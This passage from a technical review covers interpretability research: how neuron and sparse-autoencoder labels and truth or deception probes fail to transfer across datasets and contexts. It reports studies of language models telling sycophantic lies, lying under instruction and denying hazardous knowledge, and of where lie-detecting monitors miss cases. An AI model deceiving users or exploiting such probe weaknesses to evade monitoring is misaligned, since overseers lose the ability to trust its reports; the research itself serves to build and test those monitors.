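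According to the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, which lists every neuron, 69 of these neurons, more than half, received very different labels from ADE20k and Pascal. The main paper gives the number as 60. The supplement's 69 include pairs as close as "car" and "bus" or "flower" and "food", so a more lenient count could easily be lower. Other pairs are clearly different. Between ADE20k and Pascal, neuron 239 changed from "pool table" to "horse", and neuron 257 had the labels "tent" and "bus".

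These neurons may respond to both concepts, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that only 7 of the 69 exceeded the threshold for both on the same dataset. This check is weakened by differences in how the datasets name things. For example, ADE20k has the label "autobus", and every neuron in the list scores zero for "bus" on that dataset. Still, neuron 257 cannot have matched "autobus" well on ADE20k, since its best score there for any label was 0.042.

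Network Dissection always counts a neuron as on over 0.5 per cent of the dataset, so even a neuron that prefers buses to everything else could get a different label on a different dataset. Suppose buses fill 2 per cent of one dataset. All of the area where the neuron is on can then show buses, which gives an IoU of 0.5/2, or 0.25. If buses fill only 0.01 per cent of another dataset, the IoU for "bus" cannot exceed 0.01/0.5, or 0.02. Nearly all of the area where the neuron is on must then show something else, and the neuron gets its label from whatever it responds to most strongly after buses.

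Pascal and ADE20k differ a great deal in what they show. Dogs appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's pictures and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. The stability score of Yan and colleagues would not reveal that a neuron's label changes between datasets, because it resamples a single dataset.

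Explanations of the classifier's answers also changed with the dataset. For each kind of scene, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a short weighted list of labelled concepts that predicted when the model would choose it. With ADE20k, the list for an ice-hockey arena included grandstand, goal and ice rink. With Pascal, it consisted of plaything and road. The Pascal list presumably reflects the labels available in that dataset, since the model was the same. They also fitted concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each dataset. The vectors separated examples from their own dataset well, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal, but the two vectors for the same concept were on average about 85 degrees apart. That angle alone does not show that either vector fails on the other dataset, since many directions can separate the same examples.

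### Strong activations are a biased sample

A label can also mislead within one dataset if it is based only on the inputs that activate a unit most. These inputs show whether the concept is present when the unit is active, but the unit may fail to activate on other inputs that contain the concept.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not to pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Testing labels only on the three pictures that activate the neuron gives "pet" and "animal" perfect scores, because both labels fit all three. The other three pictures rule out "animal", but this test leaves them out. Testing each label only on pictures that show the concept gives "dog" a perfect score, because both dogs activate the neuron.

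A common compromise is to score a label on a mixture of the strongest inputs and random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 of each, using correlation, which had done best in their ranking test. When they added false labels to the correct concept, the score fell for 99.9 per cent of neurons if they sampled inputs evenly, but for only 60 per cent if they used the mixture. Random inputs seldom expose such a mistake, as with the neuron described as "2000 and 2001". Performance in the ranking test also dropped with the mixture, from 0.88 to 0.66.

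A label based on a unit's top examples can be too narrow as well as too broad. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a unit whose strongest inputs all show a tennis ball. Pictures generated at lower levels of activation showed green surfaces with painted lines, often with no ball, so "tennis ball" describes the unit well only near the top of its activation range.

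The GPT-2 XL descriptions that Huang and colleagues tested had both kinds of error. Their F1 score, which combines the two, averaged 0.56 out of 1. The "days of the week" neuron also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Among these 300 neurons, those with higher original scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), though all the original scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation would be hard to detect in such a narrow range.

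Huang and colleagues also asked whether groups of neurons fitted a description better than single neurons. A linear probe on the 16 neurons with the most similar descriptions reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for a probe on 16 random neurons from the same layer. The random neurons, which GPT-4 had described as something else, therefore predicted the concept almost as well.

### Labels for sparse autoencoder latents

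Those neurons and their labels come from old models. Two 2026 studies address similar questions about the latents of sparse autoencoders, which researchers now label far more often than neurons.

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested labels that people use from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents. The test used Gemma-3-27B and 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, and software can convert one into the other without loss, so the script can change while every word stays the same. Karne chose latents that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content rather than spelling or language. If such a label is right, the latent should also be active on the Serbian version.

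The latents were often inactive on the Serbian sentences, up to four times as often as on English paraphrases. They were also inactive on Serbian written in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as on Serbian written in Latin script. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because Karne had selected latents that were active on the English original, which favoured the English paraphrases. This selection does not bias the comparison between the two alphabets. Karne recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so some latents counted as inactive may have been active earlier in the sentence.

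van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had a language model label the same latents separately on four corpora: the Pile, another web collection called C4, Wikipedia and computer code. They compared the wording of the labels by embedding them as vectors and measuring cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical labels. For the small model Pythia-160M, labels from different corpora had an average similarity of 0.84. Paraphrases of one label scored 0.94, and labels that two different language models wrote from the same excerpts scored 0.85. Changing the corpus therefore altered the wording about as much as changing the labeller did, which is a far milder effect than the one in BERT. But an average over all latents can hide a minority whose labels changed completely.

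The scores meant to grade these labels were much less stable. Van der Ben and colleagues measured what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between latents. A share of 1 means each latent gets the same score every time, and a share near 0 means the scores from one run don't help predict those from the next. For detection (picking out the active excerpts), the share across corpora was 0.15 for Pythia-160M and 0.41 for the larger Apertus-8B. When they drew new examples from the same corpus, it was 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus. For one latent, five draws gave almost identical labels, but the labels' scores on another test, which involved predicting activations token by token, ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

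If a label's score falls on a second corpus, the label may be wrong there, or the sample may be unrepresentative by chance. A single score from one sample therefore can't establish whether the label fails on new data. Van der Ben and colleagues scored detection on only ten strong excerpts and ten random ones per latent, so larger samples would presumably help.

### More datasets, broader data and synthetic inputs

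Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. This is a good remedy and an easy one, as long as the datasets stay separate. Pooling them would bring the problem back. In most of the BERT comparisons, the top sentences from one corpus all outscored those from the other, so the pooled top ten would come from one corpus alone. Broden pools datasets in this way, so the single label it gives a neuron doesn't show whether ADE20k and Pascal would have produced the same label separately.

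Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probing dataset that resembles the model's training data. To measure the resemblance, they replaced the classifier's final layer with a new one, trained only on the probing dataset to reproduce the original model's predictions. The new predictions matched the originals on 75.7 per cent of pictures with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent with Pascal. The researchers treat these figures as upper limits on how much of the model any explanation from that dataset could capture. ADE20k is therefore the better choice for this model, though it still leaves out about a quarter of the model's behaviour. Resemblance to the training data is a suitable standard for a researcher who wants to know what the network learned. Someone who plans to use a unit as a monitor needs data that resembles the inputs it will monitor, which may be quite different from the training data.

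*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists studies of language models that based their descriptions on web text, chat logs, physics papers and sentences about private information. A broader corpus covers more, but a labeller who looks only at the top ten excerpts may produce a narrower label as the corpus grows, because the ten strongest excerpts out of a billion are more extreme than the ten strongest out of a thousand. Broad data helps most when the excerpts come from the whole range of activations.

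Synthetic inputs avoid the need for a dataset. The usual method, activation maximisation, starts from a random input and changes it in small steps that each raise the unit's activation. For image networks, it produces pictures of stripes or textures that people can recognise. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, tried it on 924 neurons in BERT. They allowed any mixture of words as input, including mixtures that no text could contain. The optimised inputs produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.28 for the best real word for each neuron.

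Nobody can read these optimised inputs. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, whereas "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". For one neuron in the last layer, the three words nearest to the optimised input were "contradictory", "cerambycidae" (a family of beetles) and "conflicting". For 99.7 per cent of the neurons, the nearest word was not the word that activated the neuron most. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that explanations based on real words miss most of what a neuron encodes. One could equally conclude that an input unlike anything in language is poor evidence of what the neuron does with language, since a label has to predict the neuron's behaviour on inputs it might actually receive.

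Natural-looking generated text and pictures are easier to interpret and can supply examples that a corpus lacks. However, they favour labels that are too specific, a bias that Oikarinen and colleagues trace to missing labels. For example, a tester who generates only pictures of dogs learns whether dogs activate the neuron, but not whether cats do. Huang and colleagues avoided this by also searching a large corpus for anything else that activated each neuron.

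## How far a fitted direction transfers to new kinds of input

A fitted direction, like a neuron's label, can stop matching its concept when the inputs change. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly for truth and lying, because a probe that recognised every kind of lie would let people check a language model's statements without knowing the answers.

### One truth direction or many

The directions that Marks and Tegmark fitted to simple true and false statements often worked on statements about other subjects, which suggested that a model might represent truth in one general way. But Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that probes fitted to affirmative statements failed on negated ones, and later studies reported nearly perpendicular truth directions for different tasks, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. In 2024 Bürger and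 colleagues partly explained the failure on negated statements by finding one direction for truth and another for whether a statement was affirmative or negated.

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) compared about 1,500 probes on Llama-2-13b-chat, combining eight fitting methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. The datasets ranged from film reviews to statements about which of two numbers is larger. Each probe was scored by recovered accuracy, which is its accuracy on a new dataset divided by the accuracy of the best probe fitted to that dataset. In the middle and later layers, 36 per cent of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80 per cent. The best probe, a difference in means from layer 21, averaged 92.8 per cent.

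These figures slightly overstate how well the probes transfer, because guessing also recovers part of the best probe's accuracy. On a two-choice dataset where the best probe is right 62.5 per cent of the time, a coin toss recovers 80 per cent of that accuracy. In the same comparison, the covariance correction that Marks and Tegmark apply to inputs from the fitting distribution improved accuracy on the probe's own dataset but made transfer worse. Model size also seems to matter, since a revision of Marks and Tegmark's paper found better transfer in larger LLaMA-2 models.

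### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides of the dispute could be right. They built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional ("a triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. The ethical set has 4,000 examples adapted from an older collection. The other four have about 1,200 each, half of them false. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the true statements for these four sets, then made false versions in varied ways, such as inserting "not" or changing a number, so that no single cue would identify the false ones.

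They also built a dataset of sycophantic lies. They asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, a multiple-choice science question and recorded its answer. Then they asked again, adding an invented introduction in which the user said they had a doctorate and favoured a particular option. They counted the response as a lie if the model switched from its own answer to the user's. In the matching honest case, the user favoured the answer the model had already given. The model switched to the user's answer on 8.5 per cent of questions.

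In another dataset, true and false statements follow a user's instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues label the true statements as lies because they go against what the user asked for.

Ying and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to activations from layer 33, averaged over the tokens of each answer. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples of its own kind. Probes for any one of the five kinds of truth mostly worked on the other four. For example, a probe fitted to definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe fitted to expectation-inverted lying scored even lower on the five kinds of truth, at about 0.28. The scores for transfer among those five are slightly inflated, because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and fitting method to maximise it.

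The score of 0.28 is partly due to how the data were labelled. A probe that followed literal truth perfectly would score 0 on the inverted data, so we might expect a probe fitted to that data to rank ordinary statements backwards. Whether this is a failure depends on whether a true statement made while playing a liar counts as a lie, and many people would say it doesn't.

A single probe fitted to all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions exist and that fitting a probe to one dataset often fails to find them. The joint probe can't simply be measuring literal truth, since that would give the wrong answers on the inverted data. It may be measuring something closer to whether the response is what the user asked for, with some literal truth mixed in. Its training data also included every kind of lie it was tested on, so its success doesn't show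 that it would recognise a new kind.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, give another reason to think that better directions are available. They restricted probes to a few of the directions along which the training activations varied most, and these probes performed nearly as well on the test data as probes fitted to it.

To look for narrower directions, Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first five directions all worked across domains, and the first had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. After they removed the shared directions, probes fitted to a single domain still did well on that domain but fell to near chance on the others. With another erasure method, they found directions that worked on only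 some domains. The same layer can therefore contain truth directions that generalise to very different degrees, and a probe fitted to one dataset may mix several of them.

### Comparing directions by the scores they produce

As with the vectors that Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted on two datasets, the angle between two directions says little about whether one can do the other's job. Ying and colleagues use a measure that takes the data into account, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

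cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

Here a and b are the directions of two probes, and Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test inputs.

Suppose a layer has two activations that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 0.01. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But probes that use these directions produce scores with a correlation of 0.998, because the second activation hardly changes between inputs. The ordinary cosine is misleading for real activations in the same way, on a larger scale. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations at each layer, but in this experiment most of the variation lay along fewer than 100 directions.

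Ying and colleagues fitted a probe to each dataset and compared the probes in pairs. The Mahalanobis cosine between two probes accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relationship is so close. Let s be the gap between a transferred probe's average scores for the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If the classes are equally common, the scores are normally distributed, and the best possible linear probe separates the classes very well, then

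AUROC = Φ(s/√2) and cos_Σ ≈ s/√(4 + s²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For s = 1, the AUROC is 0.76 and the cosine 0.45. For s = 2, they are 0.92 and 0.71. Both level off as s grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The relationship held across 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general language tasks, with an R² above 0.93 in every condition. With difference-in-means probes, it fell to 0.79.

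The Mahalanobis cosine is more useful for explaining transfer than for forecasting it, because calculating it requires the covariance of the test data and a probe fitted to test labels, and those labels are enough to measure the AUROC directly. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) also found that it predicted transfer better than the ordinary cosine, though less strikingly, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. They note that when the probe on the target data is nearly perfect, the Mahalanobis cosine is close to being another measure of how well the transferred detector separates the classes.

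### Chat training and steering

Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base versions, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. Probes fitted to ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. This suggests that chat training separates sycophantic lying from other falsehoods, and Ying and colleagues propose that this change might help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. But the evidence is correlational, and in the Qwen models the difference appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights.

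They then tested whether adding these directions to Llama-8B's activations affected its answers. For 1,024 factual questions, they measured the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Adding domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, while adding the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The ratio itself changed by about 5 and 7 per cent, so few answers would change. The questions tested factual recall, which closely matches the data behind many of the domain-specific directions. The general direction may therefore have done badly because it mixed in features related to sycophancy.

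### Lies that the models produced themselves

In most of these experiments, the model processed statements that someone else had written. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) instead collects 72,863 lies and honest answers that four models produced. Its main linear probe is trained on statements made under honest and dishonest instructions. Al Zami and colleagues compared this probe, read at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, with one fitted the same way at layer 40. The table gives the AUROCs of both probes and of a direction that Al Zami and colleagues built from role-play.

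| What the model lies about | Benchmark's probe, layer 20 | Same recipe, layer 40 | Role-play direction, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a persuasion game | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Facts, when told to lie | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
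| Average | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

Moving the probe to layer 40 raised its AUROC for denied knowledge from 0.12 to 0.94, but lowered its AUROC for insider trading from 0.93 to 0.34. Although the layer-40 probe ranked the 139 lies about hazardous knowledge well, it flagged none of them at the benchmark's alarm threshold.

Al Zami and colleagues fitted a separate probe to each of six datasets, these five and the instruction data. The probes averaged 0.983 on their own datasets and 0.732 on the others, and six of the 30 transfers were below chance. When they fitted a probe to five datasets and tested it on the sixth, the average rose to 0.850. This is better evidence that varied training data helps with an unfamiliar kind of lie than Ying and colleagues' joint probe provides.

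Training a probe on more varied data doesn't always help it transfer. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best on any test set. On a dataset of denied hazardous knowledge, the transferred probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B mostly scored between 0.12 and 0.19, while probes fitted to that dataset scored 0.94 or 0.95. The transferred probes for Gemma-2-27B scored between 0.35 and 0.54, so the extreme reversal seen in Mistral does not occur in every model.

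A probe with an AUROC far below 0.5 still carries information, since reversing its scores would turn an AUROC of 0.12 into 0.88. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows one way a probe can end up reversed. In the paper's game, the prompt gives the model a secret bit to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those conversations might learn either. For a Gemma-2-9B model trained to play the game, such a probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000.

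The truth could therefore still be read, but the second probe had about twice as many examples and may only have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Jayabahu does not claim that this explains the failures on other benchmarks.

Some apparent failures to transfer may come from the test data. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of models that researchers had trained to say false things, and found little evidence that most of them disbelieved what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green, for example, might have come to believe it. Cooney and colleagues also found mislabelled examples in the benchmark's data on hazardous questions.

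A probe with a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies scored only 0.52 on lies trained into 13 new models, which revealed their hidden beliefs in their written reasoning but denied them in their answers. The probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, which suggests that a badly placed threshold caused part of the loss. More recently, in *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained more flexible probes on 163,016 varied transcripts. These probes did transfer to lies about hidden goals, with AUROCs of up to 0.997.

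### When the wording gives the answer away

Al Zami and colleagues built the role-play direction without any labelled lies. They had the model play 12 deceptive and 13 honest characters, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. On Llama, this direction transferred much better than probes trained on a single dataset, averaging 0.916 against 0.732, but on Qwen2.5-72B it did worse than those probes, with 0.453 against 0.559.

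The role-play direction's high score on hazardous knowledge depended on wording. Of the 139 lies in that dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge, whereas most honest answers said that the model did know. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. The direction scored 0.721 on these replies, while random directions scored as high as 0.733.

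They had more success with a direction for knowledge. They gave the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, followed each with the same scripted denials, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This direction scored 0.793 on the identical replies. It also beat random directions on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. The lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so differences in subject matter may have contributed to these results.

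The correct label can be even easier to infer from the prompt. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) fitted a probe to lies about geography told by Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and tested it on lies about science and history. The AUROC was 1.000 for these and every other pairing of the three subjects. But every lie followed a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. As Nyoma acknowledges, a probe that detected the fiction game would have scored perfectly on all three subjects without representing anything about lying.

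When Nyoma used a bluffing game for one set of lies and the fiction game for the other, the average AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. Some signal therefore carried over to the new wording, but prompt length may account for part of it. A separate test kept the fiction game and lengthened the honest prompts to match the lying ones. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 was still 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. The filler text may have disrupted Phi-3, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

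A prompt template cannot reveal the label if it is the same for both classes. Ying and colleagues met this condition for four of their five kinds of truth by placing true and false statements after the same request for a fact. When the prompts differ between lies and honest answers, their design can greatly affect a probe's performance. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that the choice of system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance among 2,000 deception probes, more than the training data or the layer.

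### A probe that kept working

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, had better results with a narrower task. They gave language models eight pairs of words, each a noun and its assigned action, followed by 64 random tokens, and then asked for the action assigned to one of the nouns. The pairs changed on every trial, so knowing the nouns in advance did not help. A linear probe on the model's activations often identified the correct action even when the model gave the wrong one.

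They turned this into a warning signal. The signal is the probe's confidence if the probe and the model agree on the action, and the negative of that confidence if they disagree. A low value suggests that the model's answer is wrong. The natural comparison is with the model's own confidence, measured by the gap between its top two answers.

The probe was fitted once and kept fixed while the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interference changed. Under each change, the probe's signal separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did, on all six models. Its mean advantage in AUROC was 0.100 (95 per cent interval 0.065 to 0.136), compared with about 0.12 on the original task. These figures measure only the gap between the two signals, so both could have become less accurate while the gap stayed similar.

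The changes were also milder than those in the lying experiments, because the model still had to recall which action went with which noun, and a correct answer meant the same thing throughout. When Ravulapalli and colleagues made two changes at once, the average advantage fell to about 0.07. For OLMoE-1B-7B, the model on which the probe had originally helped least, the signal became less reliable than the model's own confidence.

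## Why a direction that separates the observed data fails elsewhere

A direction can perfectly separate the data it was fitted to and still fail on new inputs, for at least three reasons. It may correspond to something that merely accompanied the concept in that data. The network may encode the concept differently in different contexts. Or the network may encode the concept the same way everywhere, but represent so many concepts in the same space that no linear boundary works for every combination of them. More varied data can fix the first problem and sometimes the second, but not the third.

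### Something that accompanied the concept

In the earlier example with truth and topic, the difference in means found the right direction only because topic was spread evenly over true and false statements. Suppose instead that t averages 0.5 among the true statements and −0.5 among the false ones. The means then differ by (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1), which tilts the direction 18 degrees towards topic. More examples from the same source would give the same tilt.

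Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how well a probe can identify an object from only the things that tend to appear with it. They used the image classifier ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden. For each object, they fitted a probe to 50 pictures that showed it and 50 that did not. They then collected 50 other pictures that the probe had wrongly classified as showing the object, and trained a second probe to tell these false alarms from ordinary negatives, so the second probe for "horse" was trained without any pictures of horses. On new pictures, the second probes still identified the objects with an average accuracy of 74 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for the first probes and 50 per cent for guessing. The directions of the first and second probes for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the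 directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together.

The second probe could have learned real parts of a horse from the first probe's mistakes, since a cow mistaken for a horse has four legs and a coat as well as a field behind it. The result therefore doesn't show that most of the first probe's accuracy came from backgrounds. But it does show that accuracy reveals little about what a probe has learned, because probes trained with and without pictures of the object differed by only seven points. The fit to the training data was no more informative, since there were far more activations than pictures and every first probe separated its training examples perfectly.

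Whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, partly remedies this. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening the activations before fitting a probe can make it much less reliant on features that co-occur with the concept, even when nobody knows what those features are. This is probably because training favours small weights, and a feature that varies widely needs only a small weight. Whitening removes that advantage. It can't help if every picture of a horse in the data also shows a field and no other picture shows a field.

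### A different encoding in each context

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tried to remove one property that usually accompanies truth and tested whether the direction still failed. They gave Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from Google, yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", each paired with both possible answers, and fitted a direction that separated the factual answers from the non-factual ones. The direction also separated the answers to new questions. Then they put a short exchange before the questions, in which the user announces that it is "opposite day" and the model gives two absurd answers. With this exchange included, the non-factual answers scored higher along the direction than the factual ones.

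The model's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99 to 12 per cent after the same opposite-day exchange. The direction may therefore have followed the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues refitted the direction on questions with and without the exchange to separate the expected answer from the true one.

They then replayed two conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The refitted direction still ranked answers to general questions correctly, but it ranked answers about the conversation's subject backwards. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the ranking flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Science-fiction stories presented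 as stories had much weaker effects, and the 4B version of Gemma changed little even after the conversations.

These reversals could still be a case of the first problem, even though they look like a change in how the network encodes truth. After the chakras conversation, the model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78 per cent to zero, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95 per cent. The refitted direction could therefore be tracking which answers fit the role the model is playing, because the opposite-day examples did not separate those answers from true ones. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation in terms of role-play. Adding questions from late in such conversations to the fitting data would help to distinguish the two explanations. If a single direction then ranked all the answers correctly, even in conversations it had not been fitted to, the network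 would have been encoding truth consistently.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) gives more direct evidence that encoding depends on context. It reports a search, repeated in many contexts, for the direction that best promotes a given concept in a model's output. In early layers, the best directions for the same concept were nearly at right angles to one another. They became more alike in later layers, but in most models their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2. Directions with low cosine similarity can still have the same effect, so a better test is to use one context's direction in another. Directions transferred this way kept only 10 to 40 per cent of their alignment with the concept. However, these directions are for changing what a model writes, and directions for detecting the concept might transfer better.

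*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) argues from experiments in English that a concept's representation depends on context, but the relations among its representations stay consistent. If that holds generally, researchers might be able to predict how a direction changes in a new context instead of finding it again.

### A boundary that has to bend

The third problem can arise even if every concept keeps one direction in all contexts. Suppose the activations are a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept:

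h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Here aᵢ is the direction of concept i, and zᵢ is its strength, which is zero if the concept is absent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls this linear representation and distinguishes it from linear accessibility, the stronger claim that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each zᵢ. Researchers have often treated the two as equivalent. For example, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argued that linear representation makes a feature accessible because a neuron in the next layer can select it in a single step.

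Applying a probe with weights b to this sum shows what can go wrong:

b·h = z₁(b·a₁) + z₂(b·a₂) + … + zₘ(b·aₘ)

A probe b for concept 1 should have b·a₁ = 1 and b·aⱼ = 0 for every other concept j. If b·aⱼ isn't zero, concept j interferes by changing the score for concept 1. The concept directions don't have to be at right angles to one another. If "cat" and "happy" point in partly similar directions, a probe for "cat" can still avoid interference by being at right angles to "happy". But when there are more concepts than dimensions, a probe generally can't be at right angles to every other concept direction.

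The smallest example has three concepts in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.8, −0.6). Suppose the concepts appear in the fitting data only in two pairs, 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, always at full strength. The first pair gives the activations (1, 1) and the second gives (−0.8, 0.4). A difference-in-means detector for concept 1 has the weights (1, 1) − (−0.8, 0.4) = (1.8, 0.6). The two pairs score 2.4 and −1.2, so the threshold halfway between them is 0.6.

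| Concepts present | Activations | Score | Detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (1, 1) | 2.4 | Yes, correctly |
| 2 and 3 | (−0.8, 0.4) | −1.2 | No, correctly |
| 1 and 3, never seen | (0.2, −0.6) | 0 | No, a miss |

Concept 1 adds 1.8 to the score and concept 3 subtracts 1.8, so the two cancel out. Nothing about concept 1 has changed.

Someone who knows the three directions can still work out which concepts are active by looking for two directions that add up to (0.2, −0.6) with no negative strengths. Concepts 1 and 2 would need strengths of 0.2 and −0.6, and concepts 2 and 3 would need −0.75 and −0.25, so neither pair qualifies. Concepts 1 and 3 need strengths of 1 and 1, so they are the active ones. This search works only if at most two concepts are active. If all three were present at full strength, the activations would be (0.2, 0.4), and the search would wrongly return concepts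 1 and 2 at strengths of 0.2 and 0.4.

In this simple version, a better straight boundary exists. The first activation is above 0.1 in every combination that includes concept 1 and below 0.1 in every other, so a detector fitted to all the combinations could have found that boundary. The miss is therefore partly due to the first problem, since concept 3 appeared in the observed data only when concept 1 was absent.

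No straight boundary is enough once the strengths vary. Suppose each strength can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the detector should accept a point only when concept 1 is above 0.5. Concept 1 at 0.6 gives (0.6, 1) when combined with concept 2 at 1, and (−0.2, −0.6) when combined with concept 3 at 1, so the detector should accept both points. A linear detector that accepts both also accepts their midpoint, (0.2, 0.2). But concepts 1 and 2 produce that midpoint at a strength of 0.2 each, so the detector should reject it. The correct boundary bends at (0.5, 0), running straight up from there in one direction and down and to the left in the other.

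The bend does not show in the two pairs in the fitting data, where the vertical line through 0.5 makes no mistakes. But if the strengths are spread evenly, the line detects only 31 per cent of the cases in the unseen pair where concept 1 is above 0.5. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of geometry for other angles and finds that all the errors on the unseen pair are misses. A safety monitor that failed this way would miss cases it was meant to catch.

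### How many dimensions a linear probe needs

The search for two non-negative components is a small case of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a smaller number of measurements. By its classical results, a nonlinear search can recover k active concepts out of m from a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that linear probes need many more dimensions if they have to work for every combination of active concepts, roughly in proportion to k²·log(m/k)/log k. Adding a constant or a ReLU to the probes doesn't help much.

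The number of dimensions needed grows with the square of the number of active concepts because their interference adds up. If each active concept can shift a probe's score by μ, k of them can shift it by kμ, so keeping the total error below ε requires μ to be below ε/k. Fitting m directions into a space so that they overlap by no more than μ takes about log(m)/μ² dimensions, which is k²·log(m)/ε² when μ = ε/k.

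Barin-Pacela and colleagues work out the two formulas for a million concepts with 100 active at once. Nonlinear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical language model has 4,096 activations per layer. The first two figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation sets the formulas' unknown constants to 1. In their simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery was closer to 2. The proof behind the linear formula also doesn't cover this case, because it would apply only if the permitted error were above 2.2, and the concepts' strengths range only from −1 to 1.

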